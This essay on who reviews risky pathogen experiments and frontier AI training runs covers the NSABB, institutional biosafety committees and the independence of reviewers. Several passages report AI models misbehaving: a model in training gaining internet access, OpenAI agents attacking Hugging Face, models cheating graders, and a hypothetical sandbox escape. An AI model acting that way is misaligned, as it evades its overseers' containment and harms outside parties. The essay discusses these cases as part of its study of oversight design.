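# Who reviews dangerous experiments and AI training plans: the composition, expertise and independence of review bodies

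## What a review body does and how to judge one

In a prospective review, someone who can approve, change, delay or advise against a piece of work examines the plan before the work starts. Biologists who work with dangerous pathogens have undergone some form of this review for decades. In the United States, institutional biosafety committees (IBCs) examine experiments proposed at their own institutions, and a federal committee, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), advises on research that someone could misuse. Companies that build the most capable AI models have only recently begun to write comparable procedures for training, while governments have founded AI institutes to test the models. People in both fields disagree about who should do the reviewing.

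Review may be binding, meaning that work may not proceed without the reviewers' approval, or advisory, meaning that the decision-maker may lawfully ignore their conclusion. Some arrangements mix the two. The United States Government's *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) ordered federal funders to set up a single independent third-party review body (ITPRB) for potentially dangerous experiments. A funder must obtain the body's recommendation before paying for such work, but still makes the decision.

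### Why look at the plan before work starts

Inspectors can check most hazardous activities while they are under way, and courts can settle damages afterwards. Neither helps much once a pathogen has left the laboratory, because it multiplies in the people it infects and nobody can recall it. Even if nothing escapes, finding out at the end of an experiment is too late to prevent a laboratory from making something too dangerous to keep.

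The case for early review is less obvious for AI, because an unreleased model has no customers to harm. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), a short essay from a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, contains the main argument for it. Thieves may steal the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model. Employees may misuse a powerful system that outsiders do not know exists. The model may also pursue goals that nobody intended, during internal use or even during training. METR adds that a company can end the risk from public users by withdrawing a model, but stopping a training run does not end the risk of theft, because the company still has the weights.

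Much of this was conjecture in January 2025, but there were some actual cases in 2026. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed, during limited use by the company's own staff, in ways that pre-deployment tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access to it. On 20 September, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, a model still in training gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days. Neither event resembled an epidemic, and the company could switch the model off both times. Stolen weights are the closest parallel to a pathogen, because a thief can copy them indefinitely.

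### A gain-of-function experiment and a frontier training run

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger traits, and the disputed part of it makes dangerous pathogens more transmissible or more harmful. A standard example is the bird flu work of the virologists Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka. Wain-Hobson (2026), a critic of such work, writes in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that they turned the virus into "a novel human pathogen". Scientists who defend the work hope to learn which changes to watch for in nature, or to prepare vaccines and drugs. Reviewers must first forecast what an experiment could produce. The United States Government lists seven outcomes, among them greater transmissibility, a changed range of hosts and resistance to treatment. Funders may not support work that seeks one of these or runs a substantial risk of it, if serious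 consequences for society could follow. Work that only might lead to such an outcome goes to the ITPRB. "Might" here means that scientists with relevant expertise would expect the outcome with a non-trivial likelihood, which excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely. The reviewers then weigh risks against benefits and read a mitigation plan, which has to cover changes to the experiment as well as physical access, cybersecurity and the handling of sensitive results.

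A frontier training run trains an AI model at or near the most capable level. The model first learns patterns from an enormous body of data, and the developer then improves it in later stages. In one of these, reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, often with tools that run code. A grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, a leading system now costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch. A reviewer of such a run has to judge whether it is likely to produce a model that misbehaves, and whether the developer could contain and stop that model. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed gathering the evidence under three headings, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Alignment training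 concerns what the run rewards, since a model can learn to earn high scores by cheating. Containment concerns whether the sandbox, the sealed computing environment in which the model acts, would contain the model. Monitoring concerns whether anyone would notice misbehaviour in time to pause the run.

A plan for a virus experiment usually names the organism and the trait under study, whereas a plan for an AI training run names the data, tasks and computing power but not the abilities the model will end up with. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably and that tests before deployment do not reliably predict risk. A reviewer of a training plan is therefore judging whether the safeguards would cope with the range of models that training might produce.

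### Before training, during training, before release

Reviewers can examine an AI model at three points. Before training, they have only the plan and evidence from earlier and smaller models, so they know least about the model but can still prevent it from being built. During training, they can test checkpoints (saved copies of the unfinished model) and pause the run. Before release, they can test the finished model, and the main remaining question is who may use it and with what safeguards. A company usually starts using a model internally before releasing it (internal deployment), so a review timed to the release comes too late for that use.

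Most existing AI review takes place before release. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines European and American rules and finds that they apply mainly when a company releases a system to outsiders. Under one federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, regulators would have no enforcement power over a system that never left the company. Laws in California and New York do cover internal use, but they rely on summaries that companies write themselves and that no one independently checks. Kwon and Casper contrast this with drug trials, where a company must submit its protocol to the regulator before testing starts.

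Company rules are also weighted toward deployment. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with "High" capability needs safeguards before deployment, and only the more dangerous "Critical" level imposes requirements earlier. The risk process in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its document for legal compliance, covers models the company has deployed externally, but covers internal models only in some cases. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that companies typically plan evaluations during training as well as before and after deployment. An evaluation during training is not by itself a review that a company can fail.

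This began to change in the summer of 2026, after autonomous agents run by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was keeping its largest planned RL run on hold while it checked its safeguards on smaller ones. OpenAI made that decision before the run began. In September it went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, calling for structured safety documentation before any frontier RL run continues. This documentation is modelled on the safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI has applied the idea to training rather than deployment. By November, according to OpenAI's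 *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model had to pass one safety review to advance from research to internal use and another to reach the public. OpenAI's own staff make all of these decisions.

### Four tests of a review body

Competence is the ability of the panel as a whole, more than of any one member, to find what is wrong with a plan. The United States Government wants the ITPRB to cover molecular biology, clinical medicine, biosafety, cybersecurity, law enforcement, ethics and several other fields, and no one person knows them all.

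A conflict of interest is a tie through money, employment, career or prior commitment that could bias a reviewer's judgment. Identifying one doesn't require showing that the reviewer is actually biased. The common remedy is recusal, in which the reviewer withdraws from the case. Reviewers who are both competent and free of conflicts are hard to find, because the people who best understand a risky experiment have often built careers on similar ones. Much the same is true of frontier training, which few people outside the AI companies have done.

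A review body is captured when it persistently favours the interests of those it reviews or those who appoint it. This can happen even when no member has a disqualifying tie, for instance if a minister fills each vacancy with people known to share a view. A single decision seldom reveals capture, so detecting it requires looking at a series of decisions and preferably the history of appointments too.

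Accountability is the reviewers' duty to give reasons for their decisions to someone who can impose consequences. A published report gives reasons, but it meets only half of this duty if none of its readers can overrule the panel, replace its members or change its rules. Accountability needs to be tested separately from independence because a panel that nobody can influence may also be accountable to no one.

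### The four parts of independence

Independence is freedom from control by those whose work is under review, and it is the main protection against capture. It has four parts: appointment, pay, information and removal. A body can have some of these and lack others.

Suppose a company that is about to start a large training run sets up a committee of five. The national academy of sciences chooses the members, and nobody can dismiss them during their four-year terms, so the committee is independent in appointment and removal. But the company pays each member a yearly fee that it can raise or lower, and its staff compile the file that the members read. The model escaped the sandbox in one of the staff's ten tests, and the file omits that test. The members approve the run without knowing about the escape, so the fee need not have swayed any of them.

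Suppose instead that the academy pays the members and they may open any file and question any employee, but the company can dismiss a member at a month's notice. They read about the failed test. Whether they object depends on how much they mind losing the post, and an outsider who sees only their approval cannot tell whether they were satisfied or afraid. Members need both long terms and open files, because neither makes up for the lack of the other.

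Real arrangements can be just as lopsided. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that four outside organisations would assess its models during training and internal use. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams and can choose which staff they speak to. These powers affect both the assessors' appointment and their access to information. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported the company's reply that no standards for such work exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors may ask to speak to other staff. The terms on publication are better. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that Apollo Research, one of the assessors, says OpenAI may request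 the removal of confidential material but not of a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

### Why not let researchers judge their own risks?

The usual argument against letting researchers judge their own work is that they gain from going ahead while outsiders bear part of the harm, so someone else should decide. This argument needs two more steps to be complete.

1. The researcher gains from going ahead.
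2. People outside the project bear part of the harm if it goes wrong.
3. A person in that position will approve some work that should not go ahead, even if honest.
4. Someone else can judge the plan without that slant, and well enough to do better.
5. Therefore someone else should decide.

The first premise is hard to dispute. Scientists gain papers, grants and reputation, and companies gain revenue and a lead over rivals. Caution also has drawbacks for them. Help Net Security reported that OpenAI's stricter security in 2026 caused significant costs and delays to its research. For the second premise, METR compares AI models with consumer goods. A crash test mainly protects the car's buyer, whereas a dangerous model can hurt people who never chose to use it.

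A numerical example illustrates the third premise. Let *b* be the researcher's gain and *B* the benefit to everyone else. Let *p* be the chance of an accident, *h* the researcher's share of the harm and *H* the share that falls on others. A researcher who counts only private stakes goes ahead when *b* > *p* × *h*, but the work is worthwhile for everyone together only when *b* + *B* > *p* × (*h* + *H*). Take *b* = 10, *B* = 20, *p* = 1%, *h* = 100 and *H* = 10,000. The researcher goes ahead because the private gain of 10 exceeds the private expected harm of 1, even though the total benefit is 30 and the total expected harm is 101. The researcher can make this choice in good faith and with a perfect estimate of *p*. If *B* were 200, the work would be worthwhile, and a reviewer who looked only at harm would be wrong to reject it.

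Making the researcher liable for *H* may be enough to correct the calculation without a reviewer when accidents are small. But the damage from a pandemic would exceed what any laboratory or insurer could pay.

The most serious objection, which concerns the fourth premise, is that outsiders know less. Researchers know their organism, their equipment and their unpublished failures. A developer knows its training code and which alarms its staff have learned to ignore. Without that knowledge a reviewer may block safe work and approve dangerous work, and a biased expert could well do better than a neutral reviewer who lacks it. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in AI regulation, where regulators need information to oversee internal systems and need oversight powers to obtain that information. The outside inquiry into the Hugging Face attack is a fair example of the difficulty outsiders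 face. According to Mother Jones, its three investigators had six days on site and so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they rated well below that of human researchers.

Part of this ignorance comes from the terms of access, and better terms would reduce it. Kwon and Casper point to nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site with live monitoring data. Insiders share another part of the ignorance. OpenAI's own tests missed the failures that its staff later met in internal use, so the developer's advantage in predicting what a new model will do is probably smaller than it looks. Insiders also have no special knowledge of how an epidemic would spread through a city or how many patients a hospital could handle. The objection remains strong on technical detail, and it is a good reason to have researchers supply the facts and answer questions,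 but it does not show that they should also cast the deciding vote.

A second argument for outside review does not depend on outsiders being better judges. METR objects that companies which build powerful models in secret put the public at risk without its knowledge or consent. On this view, people are entitled to a say in the risks they bear, just as a patient is entitled to refuse an operation that the surgeon understands far better. Someone who cares mostly about accurate decisions will want a panel of experts with no stake in the outcome, while someone who cares mostly about consent will accept some loss of expertise to include members of the public.

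A reviewer also has to be someone who does not share in the benefit from the work. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, written by 卜 for the Chinese site Wallstreetcn, describes a procedure in which the team behind an OpenAI training run writes the safety case, a colleague from outside the team writes a dissent, and each of several senior leaders can veto the run. This is a real improvement on self-review, but everyone involved works for the company that profits from the model.

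American policy on pathogens leaves part of the judgment to researchers because no central panel could read every proposal in the life sciences. Scientists decide whether their own experiment could be dangerous and attest to the answer in writing. Their institution has to confirm the answer and the funder checks it. A false statement can lead to the loss of federal funding for up to five years. The ITPRB may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year.

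## Advice without authority: the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity

Work cannot start if a binding reviewer objects or does not answer, but a decision-maker can go ahead over an adviser's objection or without consulting the adviser. Rules can make advice harder to disregard by requiring officials to seek it before they act, as federal funders must now do with the ITPRB. They can also require officials to publish their reasons for not following the advice. Neither requirement applies to the NSABB's advice. The board takes up the questions the government chooses to ask it, and neither its statute nor its charter obliges the government to reply.

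### The charter

The board has met since 2005. Congress set out its present duties in December 2022, in a section of the U.S. Code titled *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity*, which limits them to "technical advice, guidance, or recommendations" for federal departments and agencies. The board's charter, posted on the National Institutes of Health web page *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)*, gives the details.

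The charter allows up to 25 voting members. The Secretary of Health and Human Services appoints them and chooses the chair. Their expertise has to include biology, infectious diseases, public health, ethics and national security, and the charter suggests 21 more specific backgrounds, among them virology, plant health, law enforcement, scientific publishing, export controls and "public perspective". Members serve terms of up to four years and may stay on until replaced. They serve as individual experts, not as representatives of their employers. At least eight departments and offices also send non-voting members, including the departments of defence, agriculture and energy, the White House science office and the office that coordinates the intelligence agencies. HHS's *NSABB Charter* (2012) also required the secretary to consult the heads of agencies that fund life science research before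 appointing anyone, and required every member to have a security clearance, but the present charter has dropped both rules.

The board cannot meet unless the designated federal officer, an NIH employee, calls or approves the meeting. The officer also prepares and approves the agenda, attends every meeting, and can adjourn a meeting in the public interest. The charter's estimate is about three meetings a year, which are open to the public unless the secretary closes them. A quorum is a majority of the appointed members, not counting anyone who has withdrawn because of a conflict of interest. NIH expects to spend $147,127 a year running the board and paying its members, and it assigns a fifth of one employee's time to support them.

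The members are fairly independent in pay, since they earn their living at universities, hospitals and companies. They have little independence in the other three respects. The secretary appoints them, nothing in the charter protects them from dismissal, and staff of an agency that funds the research under discussion decide what they hear.

### The bird flu papers

The board's best-known case began in October 2011, when the teams of Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*. Each team had produced versions of H5N1 that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers commonly use to study how a virus might spread among people. H5N1 is a bird flu virus that can kill people who catch it from poultry, and until then nobody had known whether it could adapt to spread this way in mammals. NIH had funded the research,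 and the government asked the NSABB whether the results should be published and in how much detail.

NIH (2011) announced in December that the board wanted the journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments to do harm. The board also asked the authors to explain the purpose of the work and the precautions they had taken. NIH's parent department, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), agreed and sent these "non-binding recommendations" to the authors and editors. In *Adaptations of Avian Flu Virus Are a Cause for Concern*, Berns, Casadevall and colleagues (2012) explained that the board members judged the possible harm to be unusually large and greater than the benefit of full publication. Board members and others involved called the recommendation a first, according to CIDRAP News' *US government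 urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*.

The recommendation had no legal force, and the journals were free to print everything, but it did delay publication for a while. In January, NIH reported that neither paper had appeared. Carrying out the recommendation in full proved harder. The board had wanted a secure way to send the missing details to people with a legitimate need for them, such as health officials. According to CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012), later discussions led to the conclusion that nobody could set this up quickly, if at all. Without it, leaving out the details would also keep them from the people who needed them.

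In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) held a technical meeting on the two studies. Participants discussed unpublished data and the authors clarified their findings. The authors then revised their papers, and HHS called the board back for a closed session on 29 and 30 March. The members read the new versions, talked to the authors, heard from flu experts, journal editors and public health officials, and received a classified security briefing.

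Board members voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper. On Fouchier's, 12 members voted to publish the data, methods and conclusions after some scientific clarifications, and six voted against. The NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on both sides. The majority did not think the mutations Fouchier described produced a virus that was both highly pathogenic (likely to cause severe disease) and able to spread through the air, so they saw no way to misuse the paper in the near term. They also thought knowing the mutations could help health officials recognise dangerous strains in birds and choose strains for vaccines. And they worried other countries would see the United States as withholding information they needed, which could damage cooperation against a pandemic.

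The minority thought that the altered viruses in the same manuscript were about as pathogenic as the strain they came from, and that the paper would immediately help someone misuse the research. They also doubted the benefits, because viruses in nature may evolve along different paths and surveillance at the time could not detect a highly transmissible flu virus before it spread. Kawaoka's paper worried them less because he had used less virulent strains. His virus combined a surface protein from H5N1 with genes from another flu virus, and it killed none of the ferrets, as CIDRAP News' *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* reported.

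The vote still had no legal force. On 19 April, Collins (2012) announced in his *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* that he and the health secretary agreed with the board and had told the journals so. The Dutch government was separately reviewing Fouchier's paper under Dutch law. *Nature* published Kawaoka's study in early May.

### Osterholm's complaint

Two weeks after the vote, a letter to NIH from one of the six dissenters reached the press. Michael Osterholm, who directed an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, wrote that the agenda and speakers were "designed to produce the outcome that occurred". CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) gives the fullest account of his case, but Osterholm's centre publishes CIDRAP News.

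He objected that the experts who discussed how easily others could copy the experiments did the same kind of research themselves, and that the board's advice would affect them. Nobody who worked on the front line of H5N1 surveillance spoke, although better surveillance was a leading argument for publication. Nobody presented data on vaccines or drugs. He called the security briefing one of the most incomplete he had ever heard, because it did not cover the risk that irresponsible scientists might repeat the work without proper precautions. He thought the organisers had leaned towards whatever would get the government out of its dilemma, though he did not allege a sinister motive.

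Amy Patterson, the NIH official through whom the board reported to the government, replied point by point. She denied that officials had a "right answer" and tried to steer members towards it (660 CityNews, 2012). She wrote that members had received the draft agenda a week before the meeting, and that NIH had no record of any comment from Osterholm or of any expert he wanted to invite. She also said that an agriculture department official and a senior WHO official had covered surveillance, and that many members had told her the security briefing was thorough and helpful.

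The new data and revised papers that the members saw can explain the reversal without a rigged agenda. Osterholm himself voted to publish Kawaoka's paper, and a third of the voters opposed publishing Fouchier's despite whatever slant there was. But Patterson's answer on conflicts of interest is weak. Osterholm had asked for disinterested outside experts, and she replied that the board's own members were experts chosen for their impartiality. She didn't address whether the specialists who briefed them were impartial too. The two camps disagreed about how dangerous Fouchier's viruses still were, a technical question that a virologist with nothing at stake might have helped them settle.

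Outsiders would also find it hard to tell who was right. The session was closed, and NIH staff had chosen the speakers for a meeting about research that NIH had funded. Even an honest official in that position cannot easily prove that the choice was fair. Letting the chair or the members control the agenda would have removed much of the suspicion without giving the board any power to make decisions.

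### Too late to prevent the experiments

The board reviewed the work only after it was finished. Nobody had asked its members beforehand whether the two teams should make the viruses. The viruses already existed in two laboratories, so keeping the methods secret could hinder other people from making them but could not prevent an accident with the originals. The members found that both teams had worked under rigorous safety conditions.

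In its March report, the board wrote that scientists and officials should identify biosecurity concerns early in the research, not when a manuscript is ready for publication. It also asked for guidance on whether laboratories should carry out certain gain-of-function experiments with flu, and noted that no specific guidelines existed for weighing the risks. During the meeting, Fouchier disclosed that he had already found another mutation, not described in his paper, that let the virus spread between ferrets without repeated passaging (passing a virus from one animal to the next so that it adapts). Osterholm expected the board to face the same argument again over the next manuscript.

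### Later advice and what became of it

In October 2014, the government paused funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful, and asked the NSABB how officials should evaluate such proposals in future. In 2016, the board separated a small class of experiments from the rest. According to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, the board proposed the name "gain-of-function research of concern" for work that could produce a highly transmissible and virulent pathogen with the potential to cause a human pandemic. It thought the risks might justify additional federal oversight.

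In January 2017, nearly five years after the board first asked for guidance, the White House science office published guidance for departments on reviewing proposals to create, transfer or use enhanced potential pandemic pathogens before funding them. The guidance adopted the board's central idea of extra scrutiny for a narrow class of experiments, although under a different name, and HHS set up the P3CO review group the same year. The board had influenced the design of the review but had no part in deciding which projects passed.

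Officials next asked the board to evaluate the P3CO process and the older policies on dual-use research (work that could serve harmful as well as useful ends), and to consider combining them. The board reported in March 2023, and in 2024 the government issued a single policy covering both subjects. The sequence suggests that the report had some effect, but officials did not have to explain which of its proposals they accepted. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The Congressional Research Service (2025) reports that the White House ordered its science office the day before to revise or replace the policy within 120 days, and that it was then unclear whether the older policies still applied. The replacement came in July 2026, more than ten months after the deadline. In it, the government gave the review of individual projects to the new ITPRB and did not mention the NSABB.

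### The board in 2026

NIH still lists five voting members of the board, out of a possible 25, and three of them would make a quorum. In 2012, 18 members voted on Fouchier's paper. The current chair is Rachel Levinson, a research administrator at Arizona State University. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense (2025) announced her appointment in January of that year. The other members are a safety manager at a biotechnology company, a biomedical engineer, the head of a hospital system's programme for dangerous pathogens and a retired professor of immunology.

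The latest meeting on NIH's list was on 21 November 2024, though the list may be incomplete, because it omits the closed session of March 2012. The list also shows an earlier long gap, from January 2020 to February 2022, which includes most of the first two years of the COVID-19 pandemic. It shows five meetings from June 2017 to the end of 2024. At the rate the charter now anticipates, there would have been more than 20.

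The board's legal position is also unclear. The charter on NIH's page took effect on 7 April 2024 and expires after two years unless renewed. In 2018, NIH's *Office of the Director; Notice of Charter Renewal* announced a renewal shortly before it happened. The page still shows the 2024 version, so the charter may have lapsed. Even if it has, the health secretary would eventually have to restore the board, because the statute, as reprinted by PolicyRisk, provides that the secretary "shall establish" it. But the statute sets no minimum number of voting members and no schedule of meetings, so a secretary could probably comply by appointing a few people and never seeking their advice.

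The board has one open assignment. Officials asked it to study how computer models, including AI models, could help someone design a dangerous pathogen, how to test models for that ability, and how to limit misuse without losing the benefits. None of the five members holds a post in computer science. The assignment also refers to the 2024 policy, which no longer exists. The July 2026 policy directs the White House science office to convene a group of government agencies to monitor developments in AI and biology. The board could still finish its study, but the new group gives officials little reason to wait for it.

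### Would more power have helped?

One argument for making a board purely advisory is that its members can speak freely. They are less likely to be sued over a lost grant or blamed for an epidemic if somebody else makes the decision. An advisory board may also find it easier to recruit good people, because scientists who would hesitate to rule on a colleague's project may be willing to give an opinion on it.

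The bird flu case gives this argument some support. The board's first recommendation was awkward for NIH, which had funded both projects, and six members put their dissent from the second on record. Osterholm criticised the agency directly, though CTV News reported that his term was ending, so he had little to lose. But the board's lack of formal power did not keep politics out of the discussion. The majority worried about how other countries would see the United States, which was as much a diplomatic problem as a scientific one. They had good reason to consider this, because HHS had accepted the board's advice in December and would probably do so again. Advisers come under much the same pressure as decision-makers when everyone expects the government to follow their advice.

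The evidence on recruitment is weaker. Eighteen members voted in 2012, which shows that experts will join a board with no power to decide, but not that they would have refused to join a stronger one. The current list has five members, but this doesn't prove that experts are reluctant to join, because the secretary may not have invited more.

The opposing argument is that officials can ignore an advisory board, leave it without meetings or replace it. HHS accepted both of the board's answers in 2012, but it may have done so because it respected the board or because it had steered it, as Osterholm suspected. The board's later history is stronger evidence for the argument. NIH left it without a listed meeting for long periods, and the government gave project review to a new body without having to reject a single recommendation. Officials can also dismiss advisers. In April 2026 the Trump administration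 removed all 22 members of a different advisory body, the National Science Board, as Scientific American's *Entire NSF science advisory board fired by Trump administration* reported.

Binding power would change what happens when the board's seats are empty, though it would not by itself improve anyone's judgment. If no grant for dangerous research could go out without the board's approval, a secretary who wanted the research to continue would have to appoint members and let them meet, but one who wanted to stop it could do so quietly by appointing nobody. According to GAO, two bills introduced in March 2025 would create an independent board to review and approve federal funding for high-risk life science research. Congress could also address much of the NSABB's weakness without giving it a veto, by requiring a minimum number of members, a fixed calendar, staff from outside the funding agency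 and a published reply to each report.

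## Review by an institution's own committee: institutional biosafety committees

Unlike the NSABB, an IBC must approve many experiments before they can begin. This applies at any American university, hospital or company that receives NIH money for work with engineered genetic material, and according to NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*, it covers even the projects there that NIH does not fund. But the institution sets up the committee, chooses its members and gains from the research they review.

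The arrangement dates from 1976. Undark's *The Worrying Murkiness of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (2022), a journalistic investigation, traces it to a meeting the year before at Asilomar in California, where mostly senior scientists discussed the hazards of newly invented ways to splice DNA. NIH then issued guidelines. Senator Edward Kennedy proposed an independent commission to regulate genetic engineering instead, but major scientific organisations rallied to defeat his bill. The guidelines lack the force of law, so an institution that breaks them mainly risks its funding. NIH has warned that it can suspend or end grants for such research, or require its own approval for the institution's projects.

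### Who sits on the committee

The current NIH Guidelines, last revised in April 2024, require a committee to have at least five members. Together they must understand genetic engineering and be able to judge its risks to public health and the environment. At least two must have no other tie to the institution and must represent the surrounding community's interest in health and the environment. For these two, the Guidelines suggest local health officials, members of local government bodies or people active in medical or environmental causes.

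A biosafety officer must join the committee if the institution does such research at either of the two highest of the four containment levels, grows engineered organisms in volumes above 10 litres, or works with gene drives (genetic changes built to spread through a population). The officer inspects laboratories, investigates accidents and advises the researchers and the committee.

Members may not help review a project if they take part in it, expect to do so or have a direct financial interest in it, though they may answer the committee's questions. This rule does not stop members from voting on the work of a friend, a rival or the head of their own department.

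The committee has little independence from the institution, which picks the members and usually employs all but the outsiders. The Guidelines give members no fixed term or protection from dismissal. The committee has better access to information than a national board does. The investigator writes the application, but the biosafety officer can check it by visiting the laboratory, which no member of a national board could do routinely.

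### One protocol from submission to approval

Suppose a university virologist wants to put one gene from the 1918 pandemic flu virus into an ordinary laboratory strain. She first works out which category of the NIH Guidelines covers her experiment. Some experiments need approval from both NIH and the committee, some need only the committee's approval, some can start as soon as the investigator files a notice, and some are exempt. The University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026) tells investigators who are unsure to register the work anyway. Her experiment needs the committee's prior approval and a level 3 laboratory with extra precautions, because the Guidelines require both for any flu virus with a gene from the 1918 strain.

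The investigator proposes the containment and working practices and submits her protocol. Zach Adelman, an insect geneticist who chaired the committee at Virginia Tech, told Undark that protocols there ran 50 to 100 pages. He went through them with the biosafety staff and assigned each to members who knew the subject, or to someone at another institution if nobody did. At the meeting, members assess the containment level themselves and look at the laboratory, the procedures and the training of the people involved. If they approve the protocol, they notify the investigator, who can then begin. The public record may be brief. For one new project in veterinary medicine, UC Davis' *Institutional BioSafety Committee Minutes* (2014) list the investigator, department, containment level and title, and the action "Approved".

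The virologist must return to the committee before she changes the experiment. If her virus proves resistant to both main classes of flu drug, the Guidelines allow for stricter containment. She would also need federal approval to deliberately make the 1918 virus itself resistant to the drugs that work against it.

The committee approves projects that conform to the Guidelines, and its listed duties do not include weighing the value of the research. It could have checked that Fouchier's or Kawaoka's laboratory was safe enough for a transmissible bird flu virus without asking whether anyone should make one.

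### What surveys have found

In 2004 Edward Hammond, who ran the Sunshine Project, a small group opposed to biological weapons, asked 390 institutional biosafety committees for their minutes, which NIH requires them to release on request. Many declined, and some institutions did not seem to have a working committee. Hammond told Undark that Utah State University, a centre of research on biological weapons agents, had no record of its committee ever meeting. Accounts of his results give different totals. GMWatch's *breaches in biosafety approvals at major research universities* (2005), a reposted press article, reports that he evaluated 218 college and university committees on their replies. The UCSD Guardian's *Too much secrecy in biosafety oversight, report finds* describes a Sunshine Project survey of 439 committees, in which the group judged that fewer than 5% provided adequate public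 oversight.

These figures measure openness, not the quality of review, since even a careful committee may refuse to send its minutes to an activist. NIH and the committees replied that many universities had misunderstood loosely written guidelines. That could explain why some universities withheld their minutes, but it hardly explains why some committees never met.

Surveys of hundreds of committees, conducted by a group of researchers in 2002, 2007 and 2010, came closer to measuring the review itself. According to Undark, many of the committees that answered did not train their members, and many approved some research without review by the full committee, both of which broke NIH's rules. In 2010, nearly 30 institutions reported having no formal process to ensure that relevant experiments reached the committee. Committees that barely function are unlikely to answer surveys, so these problems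 were probably more common than the surveys found.

GAO's *Role of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (1987), an older survey by Congress's auditors, gave a more favorable account. GAO wrote to the chairs of all 312 registered committees, received 261 replies, and concluded that committees generally complied with the Guidelines. However, only 41% of committees at public-sector institutions had adopted the emergency plans that the Guidelines required, compared with 73% of those at private companies. These companies may have been unusually conscientious, since only about half of the firms doing such research had chosen to register a committee. GAO also examined a case at Montana State University, where a researcher had released engineered organisms outdoors without telling the committee beforehand, so it had no chance to review the experiment.

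Undark repeated Hammond's test on a small scale in late 2021, with eight institutions in the New York area. None had supplied minutes after six weeks. Four eventually sent minutes and an invitation to a meeting, and a fifth had minutes ready after nearly five months. At the three meetings Undark's reporter observed, members discussed the research briskly and in detail, but committees that admit a journalist are probably among the better ones.

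No national approval rate seems to exist, and one would be hard to interpret. Nearly universal approval could mean that members approve plans with little scrutiny, or that the biosafety officer sends weak plans back before the vote. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* requires institutions to post the minutes of every meeting held since 1 June 2025, so researchers can now start to investigate this by counting how often committees demand changes.

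Even less is known about committees run by commercial firms, which review clinical trials for a fee. Sabai's *Introduction to the NIH Guidelines* (2026), a guide from one such firm, explains that these trials come under the Guidelines when doctors give patients engineered genetic material. Members of a hired committee do not have to judge their own colleagues, but the committee depends on clients who want approval and could hire another firm. Whether this affects its decisions is an open question.

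### When NIH overruled a committee

Adelman joined the Virginia Tech committee in 2007. Soon afterwards, NIH decided that the committee was not working properly and made its members re-evaluate all the relevant research on campus. Adelman agreed with NIH, telling Undark that investigators had been used to "minimal review, rubber-stamping".

When he became chair, he was seeking tenure, which senior colleagues would have to approve, and he sometimes had to tell senior researchers that their work fell short. Some of these conversations became confrontational. He would not have had to withdraw from any of these cases, because he had no role or financial stake in the projects. He became convinced that a committee can be effective if it has a committed chair and strong university support, but both depend on the institution.

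NIH does not routinely look for such failures. Jessica Tucker, then acting deputy director of the NIH office in charge, told Undark that the agency does not audit committees because that is not its role as a funder. It deals with problems as they arise, so a weak committee can stay weak for years if nobody complains about it.

### Arguments for and against local review

A local committee knows things that are hard to put in an application, such as whether a laboratory's ventilation keeps breaking down or whether its most careful technician has just left. It can usually answer sooner than a national panel and can revisit the laboratory a month later. Researchers may also be more willing to admit a doubt to a biosafety officer they know than to a federal inspector. Barbara Johnson, a biosafety consultant and former federal employee, told Undark that institutions have good reason to keep their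 committees strong, because a weak one can lead to trouble in many ways. She thought institutions without strong programmes were rare.

Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, has served on his own university's committee for 20 years and thinks it works well. But he considers the system unsound because the institution that will do the research is also fully responsible for judging it. Grants bring a university money and prestige, and every committee member on its payroll benefits to some degree. Recusal cannot remove this conflict of interest because all of those members would have to step aside. Ebright wants binding law and monitoring by a federal agency other than NIH.

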